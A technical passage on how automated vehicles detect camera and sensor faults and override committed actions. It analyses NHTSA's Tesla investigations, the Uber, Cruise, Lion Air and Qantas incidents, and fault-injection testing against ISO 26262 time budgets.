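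In ISO/SAE's taxonomy, *remote driving* means that a person steers or brakes from a distance, while *remote assistance* means that a person gives a driverless car information or advice. Waymo describes its own service as assistance. It says the car can send a worker a question, but the car's software remains in control and does not have to follow the answer.

Communication delay makes either form unsuitable for the braking decision. Suppose video takes a quarter of a second to reach the worker and the reply takes the same time to return. At 17 m/s, the car travels 8.5 m during these delays. If it has 1.4 seconds before it must brake again, the worker has only 0.9 seconds to understand the scene and answer, even if the worker was already watching this car. A lost connection would leave the car with no answer, so it must be able to stop safely without one.

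A remote worker is more useful once the car has slowed down or stopped, but may be relying on the faulty camera. People can often spot mud on a lens, but a frozen image or one from a misaligned camera can look normal. If the worker has only that image to judge whether the road is clear, their "yes" is not independent evidence.

Remote workers are therefore better at correcting a neural network's interpretation than at detecting a camera fault. A worker could recognise that the "truck" in the earlier car-park test was a poster, because the camera had recorded the poster accurately. To judge a suspect camera, the worker needs the monitor's report, the time of each image, and views from other cameras, radar or lidar. The car should also prompt the worker to describe what they see before it shows its plan, because asking them to approve a finished plan makes automation bias more likely.

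International rules do not yet settle how this should work. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* (2026) lists remote assistance among the topics that the first UN rules on automated driving systems leave for future consideration. The new UN regulation is still legally a draft. The UN notified countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

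### Blame and the value of a human override

Giving a person an override also shifts some of the blame for a crash onto that person. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes online experiments published in *Cognition*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into another vehicle. Half learned that the car also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. They condemned the owner more and considered the manufacturer less liable than the other participants did, but they still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. A later experiment with 454 Americans linked the extra blame to the beliefs that the person had helped cause the accident and could have prevented it.

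People may blame the driver even when they recognise that the driver had little chance to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash in which a partially automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over. Participants judged distracted drivers less able to avoid the crash, but did not shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. They rated the driver's responsibility an estimated 56 points higher than the manufacturer's on a 100-point scale. Whether the driver had chosen to use the entertainment system or had started daydreaming made no significant difference.

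These experiments measured public opinion about imagined crashes, not how courts assign liability or how much safety an override adds. The safety argument for an override is that a person can correct mistakes the car cannot detect. The test-track results suggest that this argument is strongest when the person adds braking.

The argument is weaker for cancelling an emergency stop. Suppose 1,000 of every million emergency stops are mistaken. If drivers cancel 22% of the mistaken stops, as in the simulator, and only 0.1% of the justified ones, they end 220 mistaken stops but also 999 justified ones. Each wrong cancellation may allow the collision that the stop was meant to prevent. An accelerator override therefore needs protection against hasty use, such as the three-step pedal sequence described earlier.

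A manufacturer should not be able to avoid responsibility by providing an override that nobody could have used. Investigators need to know when the monitor found the fault, when the car alerted the driver and when it became too late to abort the manoeuvre. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to record takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and driver overrides, but the timestamps need only be accurate to within one second, which is too coarse to establish whether the driver had one second or two to respond.

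## What crashes and defect investigations show

Crash records rarely contain every timestamp an investigator would want, but some come close. To compare a crash with the braking example, it helps to know what the vehicle had committed to doing, which evidence was wrong, whether and how soon a check detected the error, and what the vehicle did next. In some of the best-documented crashes, the sensors worked but the software misinterpreted their data, so even a perfect lens test would not have detected a fault.

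### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor called the *degradation detection system*, which is meant to recognise when something impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether the monitor works.

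NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA knew of four when it opened the investigation. In each of the four, a Tesla using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and in one the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

In these crashes, the car was committed to driving on even though its cameras could no longer capture a clear view of the road. Glare, fog and dust are environmental faults, and NHTSA does not allege that the cameras were broken. If the car should have slowed down or alerted the driver and did neither, that was a missed override.

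In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Drivers need an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, so an alert that late is almost no use to them.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. If the software lost track of the vehicle, it had already estimated that the vehicle was there, so it could have stayed cautious by treating the space as unknown when the detections stopped. If it never detected the vehicle, only a check on how far the cameras could see would have given it a reason to slow down.

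Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three crashes, and Tesla identified no effect on the other six.

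In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that precedes either closing an investigation or seeking a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is now concerned about the updated detection system as well as the original, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. It did not know at that point when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

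The count of nine crashes may also be too low. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, but Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In a separate audit of late crash reports, NHTSA (2025) recorded Tesla's explanation that a data collection problem, which Tesla said it had since fixed, had caused the delays.

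The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in ordinary conditions, but even a complete count of crashes would not give a failure rate. Such a count leaves out the times the system noticed fog in time and the driver took over without incident, as well as the number of kilometres the cars drove in poor visibility.

### The time intervals NHTSA requested

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Request 7 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) breaks the response to poor visibility into stages much like those in the response timeline at the start. For each condition in which FSD disengages, and for each level of severity, Tesla has to give four intervals:

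| Interval requested | What it measures |
|---|---|
| From the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | The detection delay |
| From recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | The supervisor's decision time |
| From first detection until the system alerts the driver | How long the driver remains unaware of a known problem |
| From the alert until the system disengages | The time the driver has to take over |

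Tesla must also describe any braking, steering or other control action at or before disengagement, and list the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

In fog, the first interval starts earlier than it would for a dirty lens. Mud impairs the camera as soon as it lands, but a camera can often pick up a fog bank before the car enters it. A good monitor could detect the problem while the picture is still usable, and the car could slow down in advance.

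Braking while the car waits for the driver to respond can shorten the total stopping distance more than a slightly faster alert would. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s takes 1 second to recognise the obscurity and another 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, who takes the average 2.72 seconds to brake. The car covers about 127 m before braking begins and another 75 m while stopping at 6 m/s², a total of 202 m. If the car instead began to brake at 3 m/s² as soon as it recognised the problem, and the driver then braked at 6 m/s², the total would fall to about 146 m.

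For each crash in which FSD was engaged during the 15 seconds before impact, NHTSA also wants the speed at impact and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash. Tesla has to count the alerts by type, including any that the system recorded but did not show to the driver. These unshown alerts could reveal whether the monitor failed to detect a problem or detected it without alerting the driver, who would see no warning in either case.

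NHTSA also asks how many correct and false detections two versions of Tesla's "Vision Failsafe" software produced, and at what threshold each version triggers an alarm. With those counts, it could estimate how likely an alarm is to be correct, as long as it corrected for any difference in how common poor visibility is in the test data and on ordinary roads. Another request asks how far away the system can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA could use those distances to work out how fast the car can safely go in each condition.

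In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and wants any tests of how the change affects drivers. A silent yellow message helps only a driver who looks at the display, and in fog or glare a driver should be looking at the road. A quieter alert could still be defensible if the old one often sounded when nothing was wrong.

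NHTSA also asks about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss, but says the contents are unknown. The document therefore does not yet settle the camera-only dispute described earlier.

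Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one for crash-by-crash timings. The request for the four intervals kept its August deadline. Both deadlines had passed by December 2026, but no public version of Tesla's answers was known.

The answers may never become public. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep all of an earlier reply in the same investigation confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought the same protection for marked information about eight reported incidents. NHTSA can still use confidential figures to decide on a recall, but engineers elsewhere cannot use them to set their own detection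 delays.

### Tesla's unneeded braking

Tesla also dealt with the opposite error after it sent a software update on 23 October 2021 to drivers testing an early version of FSD. Some of the cars began to give false collision warnings and apply their emergency brakes for no reason. FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error* attributes this to a communication error between two onboard chips. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* explains that the resulting inconsistency could make a car detect other vehicles as having negative velocity.

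If a self-driving car's software wrongly assigns a negative velocity to the vehicle ahead, it can detect an emergency where there is none. Suppose both vehicles are travelling in the same direction at 30 m/s, 50 m apart. The gap is constant, so the car has no reason to brake. If the software assigns the vehicle ahead a velocity of −5 m/s, meaning that it is coming towards the car, the two appear to be closing at 35 m/s and will seem due to collide in about 1.4 seconds.

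The cameras in this example work normally, and their images could pass every quality test. A consistency check would be more likely to catch the false reading. The vehicle ahead would need to decelerate at 350 m/s², about 36 times the acceleration of gravity, to go from 30 m/s to −5 m/s between two frames a tenth of a second apart. No vehicle can do that without hitting something, so a monitor could reject the reading before the car braked.

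The affected cars sounded a chime and displayed a message when they braked, but a collision warning alerts the driver to a hazard, not to bad evidence for it. The correction came from people at Tesla, who uninstalled the update and issued a new version after receiving reports of the false braking. Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021* dates the start of the remedy to 25 October, two days after the faulty release, and puts the number of cars at 11,728. The recall was fast, but it could not help a driver whose car was already braking.

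NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes a larger inquiry into milder braking, covering 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners complained that their cars slowed suddenly with cruise control or a more advanced assistance system on, although the lane ahead was empty. NHTSA treated this as separate from automatic emergency braking. After removing duplicates, it counted about 25,900 incidents from complaints it received and Tesla's records.

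Many drivers reported the problem on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the road surface. This suggests the software misread clear camera images, but NHTSA did not establish a cause. The agency noted that some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the mid-2021 change from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone.

NHTSA closed the inquiry without requiring any action. Its closing document bears the date 29 June 2026, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the decision on 2 July, the day NHTSA sent Tesla its letter about poor visibility. NHTSA gave several reasons:

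- It identified no collisions.
- The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely.
- The braking did not shorten the gap to the following vehicle enough to cause a collision.
- Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 that addressed the problem, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

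Rough figures support the third reason. If a car loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 6.7 × 1.5 ≈ 10 m. A driver following at 20 m would still have 10 m left. In the opening example, the car brakes to a standstill and the same driver runs into it. The amount of speed lost therefore strongly affects the harm from a mistaken slowdown, and it also changes the threshold for releasing the brakes.

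NHTSA's other reasons are less conclusive. Complaints rose when the recall and the inquiry were in the news, so part of the later decline may reflect fading publicity. A complaint database can also omit a collision that nobody linked to the braking. NHTSA states that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

Drivers are better at correcting a mild error than a convincing false emergency. The drivers who complained had typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking, but their cars had slowed briefly on a road they could see was empty. Few drivers in the earlier simulator study pressed the accelerator when their car sounded a collision warning and braked to a stop.

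One item in the July letter concerns both Tesla investigations. In it, NHTSA asks for every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed, such as more missed detections. No published evidence shows that such a change contributed to the nine crashes. The request is still justified, because a threshold that gives passengers a smoother ride can also keep a monitor from raising an alert in fog.

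Two fatal crashes reported in September 2026 show how dangerous an unexpected stop can be. Both involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped from the public reports, so these crashes cannot yet count as evidence of a sensing fault.

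### Uber in Tempe: good sensors and a discarded history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report reconstructs what the software concluded as the car approached:

| Time before impact | What the software concluded or did |
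|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects an object, which the software classifies as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Lidar detects it, and the software classifies it as "other" and stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | The software classifies it as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | The classification changes to "unknown", and the car plans to steer around it |
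| 1.2 seconds | The software classifies it as a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow down |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software misinterpreted their data. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 110 m away and travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). Braking at 6 m/s², it would have needed about 33 m to stop.

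Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Without earlier positions, it could not calculate a velocity, so it generally assumed the object was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the software predicted the object would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle might. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

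The changing labels showed that the software could not reliably identify the object it was tracking. When it dropped a doubtful label, it also discarded the object's past positions, which were still reliable evidence. A series of positions moving sideways across the road shows that something is crossing, whether it is a vehicle, a bicycle or a person.

Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the car held back emergency braking while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over.

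When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg and probably could not have stopped in time. But if it had begun braking at 7 m/s² 0.2 seconds later, it would have hit her at roughly 10 m/s rather than 17 m/s. Uber's software was also designed not to brake at full strength just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, so when the delay ended, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

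Two other safeguards were missing. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator had been looking down at a phone and took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and oversight among the contributing factors.

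### Cruise in San Francisco: a harmful fallback

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but had almost no time, and ran the pedestrian over. Braking, its main action up to that point, was appropriate.

The taxi stopped, but its software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, according to a January 2024 engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent. The taxi would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision, but its rules called for pulling over after a side impact. It therefore drove forward about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

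The car committed to pulling over, a minimal risk manoeuvre that served as its fallback, because its software misjudged where the impact had occurred. Pulling over would have been sensible after a light knock on the door. Exponent found that one of the side cameras could see the pedestrian's feet and lower legs, but the software did not correctly identify or keep tracking them, so a faulty sensor was not to blame.

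The software had detected a person in front of the taxi just before the collision and had no evidence that the person had moved away. Without a current track of the person, it should have treated the space under and around the taxi as unknown, and there is little reason for a vehicle that has just hit someone to drive into unknown space. Staying stopped for a few more seconds would have blocked a lane, which is minor compared with the risk of injuring the person further.

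The car stopped when its software detected abnormal wheel behaviour caused by the pedestrian's body. This check worked only after the harm had occurred, and it did not identify the cause. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in similar circumstances. It estimated that a comparable event could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal reliably.

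The case also shows that company accounts of crashes can omit important facts. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. Without the recorded video, an investigator could have classed the event as a well-executed emergency stop.

### Two aircraft with bad angle-of-attack data

Two aviation cases are clearer examples of automatic systems acting on false data. Both involve the *angle of attack*, the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so a flight computer may push the nose down to prevent a stall.

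On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported in 2019 that the Boeing 737 MAX's left angle-of-attack sensor was miscalibrated and read about 21 degrees too high. A flight-control function called MCAS used only that sensor. The false reading indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. The pilots countered it with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before they lost control.

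A sensor on the other side of the aircraft was working, but MCAS did not compare the two. A message that should have told the pilots that the sensors disagreed did not appear, because Boeing's software had wrongly tied it to an optional display. The pilots' override stopped each movement of the tail but did not remove the fault that caused the next one. On the previous flight, another crew with the same fault had ended the cycle by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. After a second fatal crash in 2019, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high reading.

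The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 did check its sensor data, but on 7 October 2008 it suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, and did so again less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, many by hitting the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report traced the false readings behind the pitch-downs to a unit that processes air and motion data. The sensors on the outside of the aircraft were sound, but the unit sometimes labelled one kind of data as another, so an altitude value could arrive as an angle of attack.

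The flight computers received angle-of-attack values from three sources. When they detected a sudden spike in one of them, they ignored the new values and used the last good one for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as genuine. A car that starts using its camera again after a fixed pause, without testing it first, has the same weakness.

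The comparison with cars has limits. The Qantas aircraft lost 650 feet in the first plunge and had tens of thousands of feet to spare, and the Lion Air crew had several minutes, while the car in the braking example has about a second and a half. Aircraft also have trained pilots at the controls and no driver following 20 m behind. Most importantly, an aircraft can usually fly safely without the function that is pushing its nose down, so a disagreement between two sensors is reason enough to switch that function off, but a car that releases its brakes whenever two sensors disagree may hit something. The aircraft cases support comparing sensors and preventing repeated action on the same bad data, but they do not justify always cancelling what a suspect sensor caused.

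### The cases compared

None of these vehicles detected a fault partway through a manoeuvre and then chose well whether to continue, soften or abandon it. This is partly because agencies investigate harm and complaints, so a car that eased off the brakes after a lens alarm and drove on safely would probably leave no public record.

| Case | Committed action | What was wrong | Whether and when a check noticed | What happened next |
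|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in poor visibility | Keep driving | Glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras' view | Not at all, or too late to help | Nine crashes, one fatal |
| Tesla's 2021 recall | Emergency braking | A communication fault between chips produced false velocities | Drivers reported it after the braking | Tesla withdrew the software |
| Tesla's unexpected braking | Sudden slowing | Cause not established, possibly misread shadows | Drivers noticed during the braking | Drivers typically pressed the accelerator |
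| Uber, 2018 | Keep driving | Software misclassified a pedestrian and discarded the tracking history | It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact | It waited one second, then slowed gradually |
| Cruise, 2023 | Pull over after a collision | Software identified the wrong type of impact | Abnormal wheel behaviour, after the dragging began | The taxi stopped after about 6 m |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Push the nose down | One sensor was wrongly calibrated | No automatic comparison of the two sensors | The action repeated until the crash |
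| Qantas 72, 2008 | Push the nose down | A processing unit mislabelled data | Computers rejected the first spike but accepted a later one | Two sudden plunges, then a safe landing |

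## Testing the override and judging it adequate

Crash records contain no clear example of a successful override, so anyone approving an override function must rely mainly on tests. The most useful method is *fault injection*, in which testers introduce faults in simulation or on a test vehicle and observe the response.

### What to measure

A test can disprove the claim that a car "responds safely to sensor faults" only if the claim includes numbers. The five measures below provide them, with illustrative targets for the braking case, where another driver is 20 m behind.

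| Measure | How to calculate it | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault to the monitor's alarm | Under 0.5 seconds for 99% of injected faults |
| Missed overrides | Share of actions based on bad evidence that the supervisor leaves alone or changes too late | Under 1% |
| False overrides | Number of sound actions that the supervisor changes, per action and per kilometre | Under one per 100,000 km |
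| Time to a safe state | Time from the alarm until the car has stopped or reached a speed its remaining sensors can support | Under 6 seconds |
| Harm from the override | Collisions and near misses, compared with the same run without the override | No added collisions, and at least 5 m left to the driver behind |

An average detection delay can leave out the worst failures, which are the faults the monitor never detects. If a monitor detects 90 of 100 injected faults in 0.3 seconds each and misses the other ten, its average delay is still 0.3 seconds. Testers should therefore report the share of undetected faults next to the delay.

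The two error rates must come from the same software with the same settings. Otherwise a supplier could make both look good by reporting each at a different alarm threshold.

Tests should measure harm separately because the error rates leave out some bad outcomes, such as the earlier case in which the lens was dirty but a stalled van was also in the way.

Collisions are rare even in tests, so testers also need a measure that reveals danger before anyone crashes. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, compared such measures on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. When an override involves braking, the relevant distance is between the car and the vehicle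 behind it.

### A fault-injection campaign

A campaign for the braking and lane-change cases could run as follows:

1. **Choose the faults.** Take some from each category described earlier, from cracked lenses to crashed camera software. Include faults that leave the picture looking normal, and faults in the monitor itself.
2. **Vary the severity.** A thin film of dirt that leaves the object visible tests for false overrides, while a fully blocked lens tests for missed ones.
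3. **Vary the onset.** Start the fault ten minutes before the manoeuvre, one second before it, as it begins, half a second into it, and after the point of no return.
4. **Change what is really there.** Run each case with the road empty and with a real object in the way. On an empty road, a supervisor that always releases the brakes would get a perfect score.
5. **Repeat the scene without the fault.** Keep the traffic and the simulator's random numbers the same, so that any difference comes from the fault or the override.
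6. **Record the whole response.** Continue until the car reaches a safe state or crashes, and include what the vehicles around it do.

The fifth step works best with four versions of each scene:

| Fault | Override function | What the run reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | On | Normal behaviour, and any false overrides |
| Injected | Off | The harm the fault does if nothing intervenes |
| Injected | On | Whether the override reduces that harm |
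| None, but testers trigger an alarm | On | The harm a false alarm can do |

Twelve faults, four severities, five onset times, two manoeuvres and two versions of the road give 960 combinations. Repeating each one 30 times in different traffic makes 28,800 runs with a fault. At 20 seconds per run, that is 160 hours of simulated driving, which ten computers running in real time could finish in 16 hours. Testers can then repeat a sample of these runs on a track with a real car and foam obstacles, because a simulator may misrepresent how a dirty lens scatters light or how quickly the brakes respond.

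### What existing studies have tested

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that combines cameras and lidar. Their method centers on comparison with a fault-free run. They argue that earlier experiments with camera failures did not establish whether the faults caused the safety violations, since some violations might have happened anyway.

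Their method, called FADE, models 16 types of camera fault, seven caused by damage to the camera and nine by its surroundings, as well as lidar faults. For rain on the lens, it changes the brightness of each pixel according to a formula:

*I*′ = (1 − *L*) × *I* + *L* × (*t* × *I* + (1 − *t*) × *N*)

Here *I* is the pixel's original brightness, *L* is 1 under a streak of rain and 0 elsewhere, *t* is the streak's transparency and *N* is random noise. If the noise is close to zero, a pixel with a brightness of 200 drops to about 120 under a streak with a transparency of 0.6. A genetic algorithm then searches for faults that lead to safety violations by repeatedly varying and recombining the most promising settings.

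The search found violations in simulation, and the researchers reproduced more than 60% of them with a real car. That is good evidence that the faults matter outside the simulator, although a sizeable minority of the simulated violations may not have carried over. This kind of search cannot provide a failure rate, because it deliberately looks for the worst settings. A reviewer can use it to find cases that the designers did not think of.

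In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) alter the perception software's output before it reaches the software that plans and controls the car, without changing the sensors. They call the resulting errors hallucinations. One example is an insect that landed on a rear camera and appeared as a giant fly in the car's reconstructed view of its surroundings.

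In 18,356 simulations, cars crossed an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path. Of these simulations, 9,661 included an injected error and 8,695 did not. Five of the six types of error significantly increased the odds of a collision: missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delayed data and errors in an object's direction. The sixth, a drift in position along a straight line, did not significantly increase collisions but brought the cars significantly closer to other vehicles, a loss of safety margin that a test counting only collisions would have missed.

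Injecting errors at this point lets testers compare cars with completely different sensors, but it bypasses any monitor that examines the sensor data. If testers injected a phantom object, the planner would receive it while a lens check still received a clean picture. The method can therefore test how a supervisor responds to an alarm, but not how long the monitor takes to raise one.

The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues is better suited to measuring that delay. It contains 94 fault routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. Testers can schedule a fault as a burst with a known first and last frame, and the toolkit labels every frame with the fault's category, severity and the affected part of the sensor. At ten frames a second, a tester could measure detection delay to the nearest tenth of a second.

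Possenti and colleagues demonstrated the routines with visual examples on Boreas, a collection of recorded drives. The car in a recording cannot react to an alarm, so if a monitor raises one halfway through a braking manoeuvre, the car keeps braking as it did in the original drive.

None of the three studies measures recovery after a car has committed to an action. Tian and colleagues count safety violations, and Nascimento and colleagues measure collisions and the smallest distance to another vehicle. Crossing an intersection is a committed action, but these measures don't show how quickly the car recognised an error or whether it changed course well. To test this, a tester could connect the toolkit's camera routines to a simulator in which the car can respond, and start the fault when the planner commits to braking.

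### The fault-tolerant time interval

Test results need a deadline to compare against. ISO 26262 provides one with the *fault-tolerant time interval*, which runs from the start of a fault to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism reacted. For an override, detection, decision and execution must all fit within it:

*t*_detect + *t*_decide + *t*_execute < fault-tolerant time interval

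Suppose mud hits the lens and the car almost immediately starts braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s for an object that does not exist. As in the opening example, a driver 20 m behind brakes just as hard 1.5 seconds later. If nothing intervenes, the two cars collide about 3 seconds after the first starts to brake.

The supervisor cannot use all of that time, because easing the brakes takes a while to help. If the braking drops to 3 m/s² after *T* seconds, the smallest distance between the two vehicles is 13.25 − 9*T* metres, which reaches zero when *T* is about 1.47 seconds. If easing the brakes is the planned response, engineers should set the deadline at about 1.4 seconds instead of 3.

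| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A first check fails | 0.1 seconds |
| An independent second check confirms the fault | 0.4 seconds |
| The supervisor decides | 0.1 seconds |
| Brake pressure falls | 0.2 seconds |
| Reserve | 0.6 seconds |
| Total | 1.4 seconds |

The response takes 0.8 seconds without the reserve and leaves 6 m between the vehicles. Every further tenth of a second costs 0.9 m.

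The deadline also depends on the traffic. With the other driver 10 m behind, the supervisor would have less than 0.4 seconds, so the 0.8-second response would come too late and the vehicles would collide at about 5 m/s. If the supervisor eased the brakes after the first failed check, without waiting for confirmation, the response would take 0.4 seconds and the impact speed would fall to about 1.4 m/s. ISO 26262 allows for this kind of intermediate stage, called emergency operation, which keeps the vehicle safe between the first reaction to a fault and the final safe state.

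Each row of the budget needs its own test. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), ISO 26262 encourages developers to link every safety requirement to the tests that support it. Reviewers should ask for the slowest times measured under a full computing load, because a decision that usually takes 0.1 seconds may take longer when the road is crowded.

### When the camera works as built

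Low sun can blind a working camera. Because nothing has malfunctioned, there is no fault from which to measure response time under ISO 26262, and a car could fully meet that standard and still drive too fast into glare. The companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, along with those from foreseeable misuse.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun over a wet road, that turn a system limitation into a hazard. They then improve the design or restrict where and how the car may drive, and test the result. They must also look for hazardous conditions that nobody has identified, which is harder because a list of known problems doesn't reveal the unknown ones.

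For glare, a useful test measures how far the camera can reliably detect an object as the sun gets lower. If that distance falls from 100 m to 60 m and no other sensor can make up the difference, the highest safe speed falls from 26 m/s to 20 m/s, according to the earlier table for braking at 4 m/s². The test should then check whether the car slows down before its view shortens. The Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and dust raise this question. Both standards can apply to combined faults, such as the cracked lens that lets in moisture.

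UL 4600 sets out what a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, should address for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800 covers their AI components, including the data used to train and test them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 as difficult to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data, so a certificate listing such standards does not replace the test results.

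### What road mileage can and cannot establish

Suppose a fleet drives 300,000 km without a false override. If false overrides occur independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is e^(−λ*n*). That chance is 5% when λ*n* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is below

3 / 300,000 km = 1 per 100,000 km

A single false override in the same distance would weaken the result to about one per 63,000 km.

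The calculation assumes that the test kilometres resemble the driving the car will do later. Driving 300,000 km on dry summer motorways provides little evidence about driving in low winter sun. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, since an update to the monitor can change how often it raises an alarm.

Counting kilometres can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a false override can happen only during a committed action such as hard braking. If the cars brake hard once every 1,000 km, a fleet that has driven 300,000 km has braked hard only 300 times. If none of those brakings was falsely overridden, the test supports a false-override rate below about 1% of hard brakings.

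Missed overrides are far harder to rule out by driving, because they can occur only when a fault coincides with an action that depends on the faulty sensor. Suppose this happens once every 10 million km. To support a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, the car would have to handle 29 such cases without a miss, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. That would take about 290 million km of driving, or 29 years for a fleet of 100 cars that each drove 100,000 km a year.

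A count of missed overrides on the road might be too low. A monitor that fails to detect a fault does not record it, and a missed override that causes no crash can look like ordinary driving. In a fault-injection test, the tester knows when the fault began and so can count every miss.

Injection can also provide enough cases quickly. It takes 29 runs without a miss to support a miss rate below 10%, and 299 to support one below 1%. The runs must differ, because 299 repeats with the same smear of mud amount to little more than one test.

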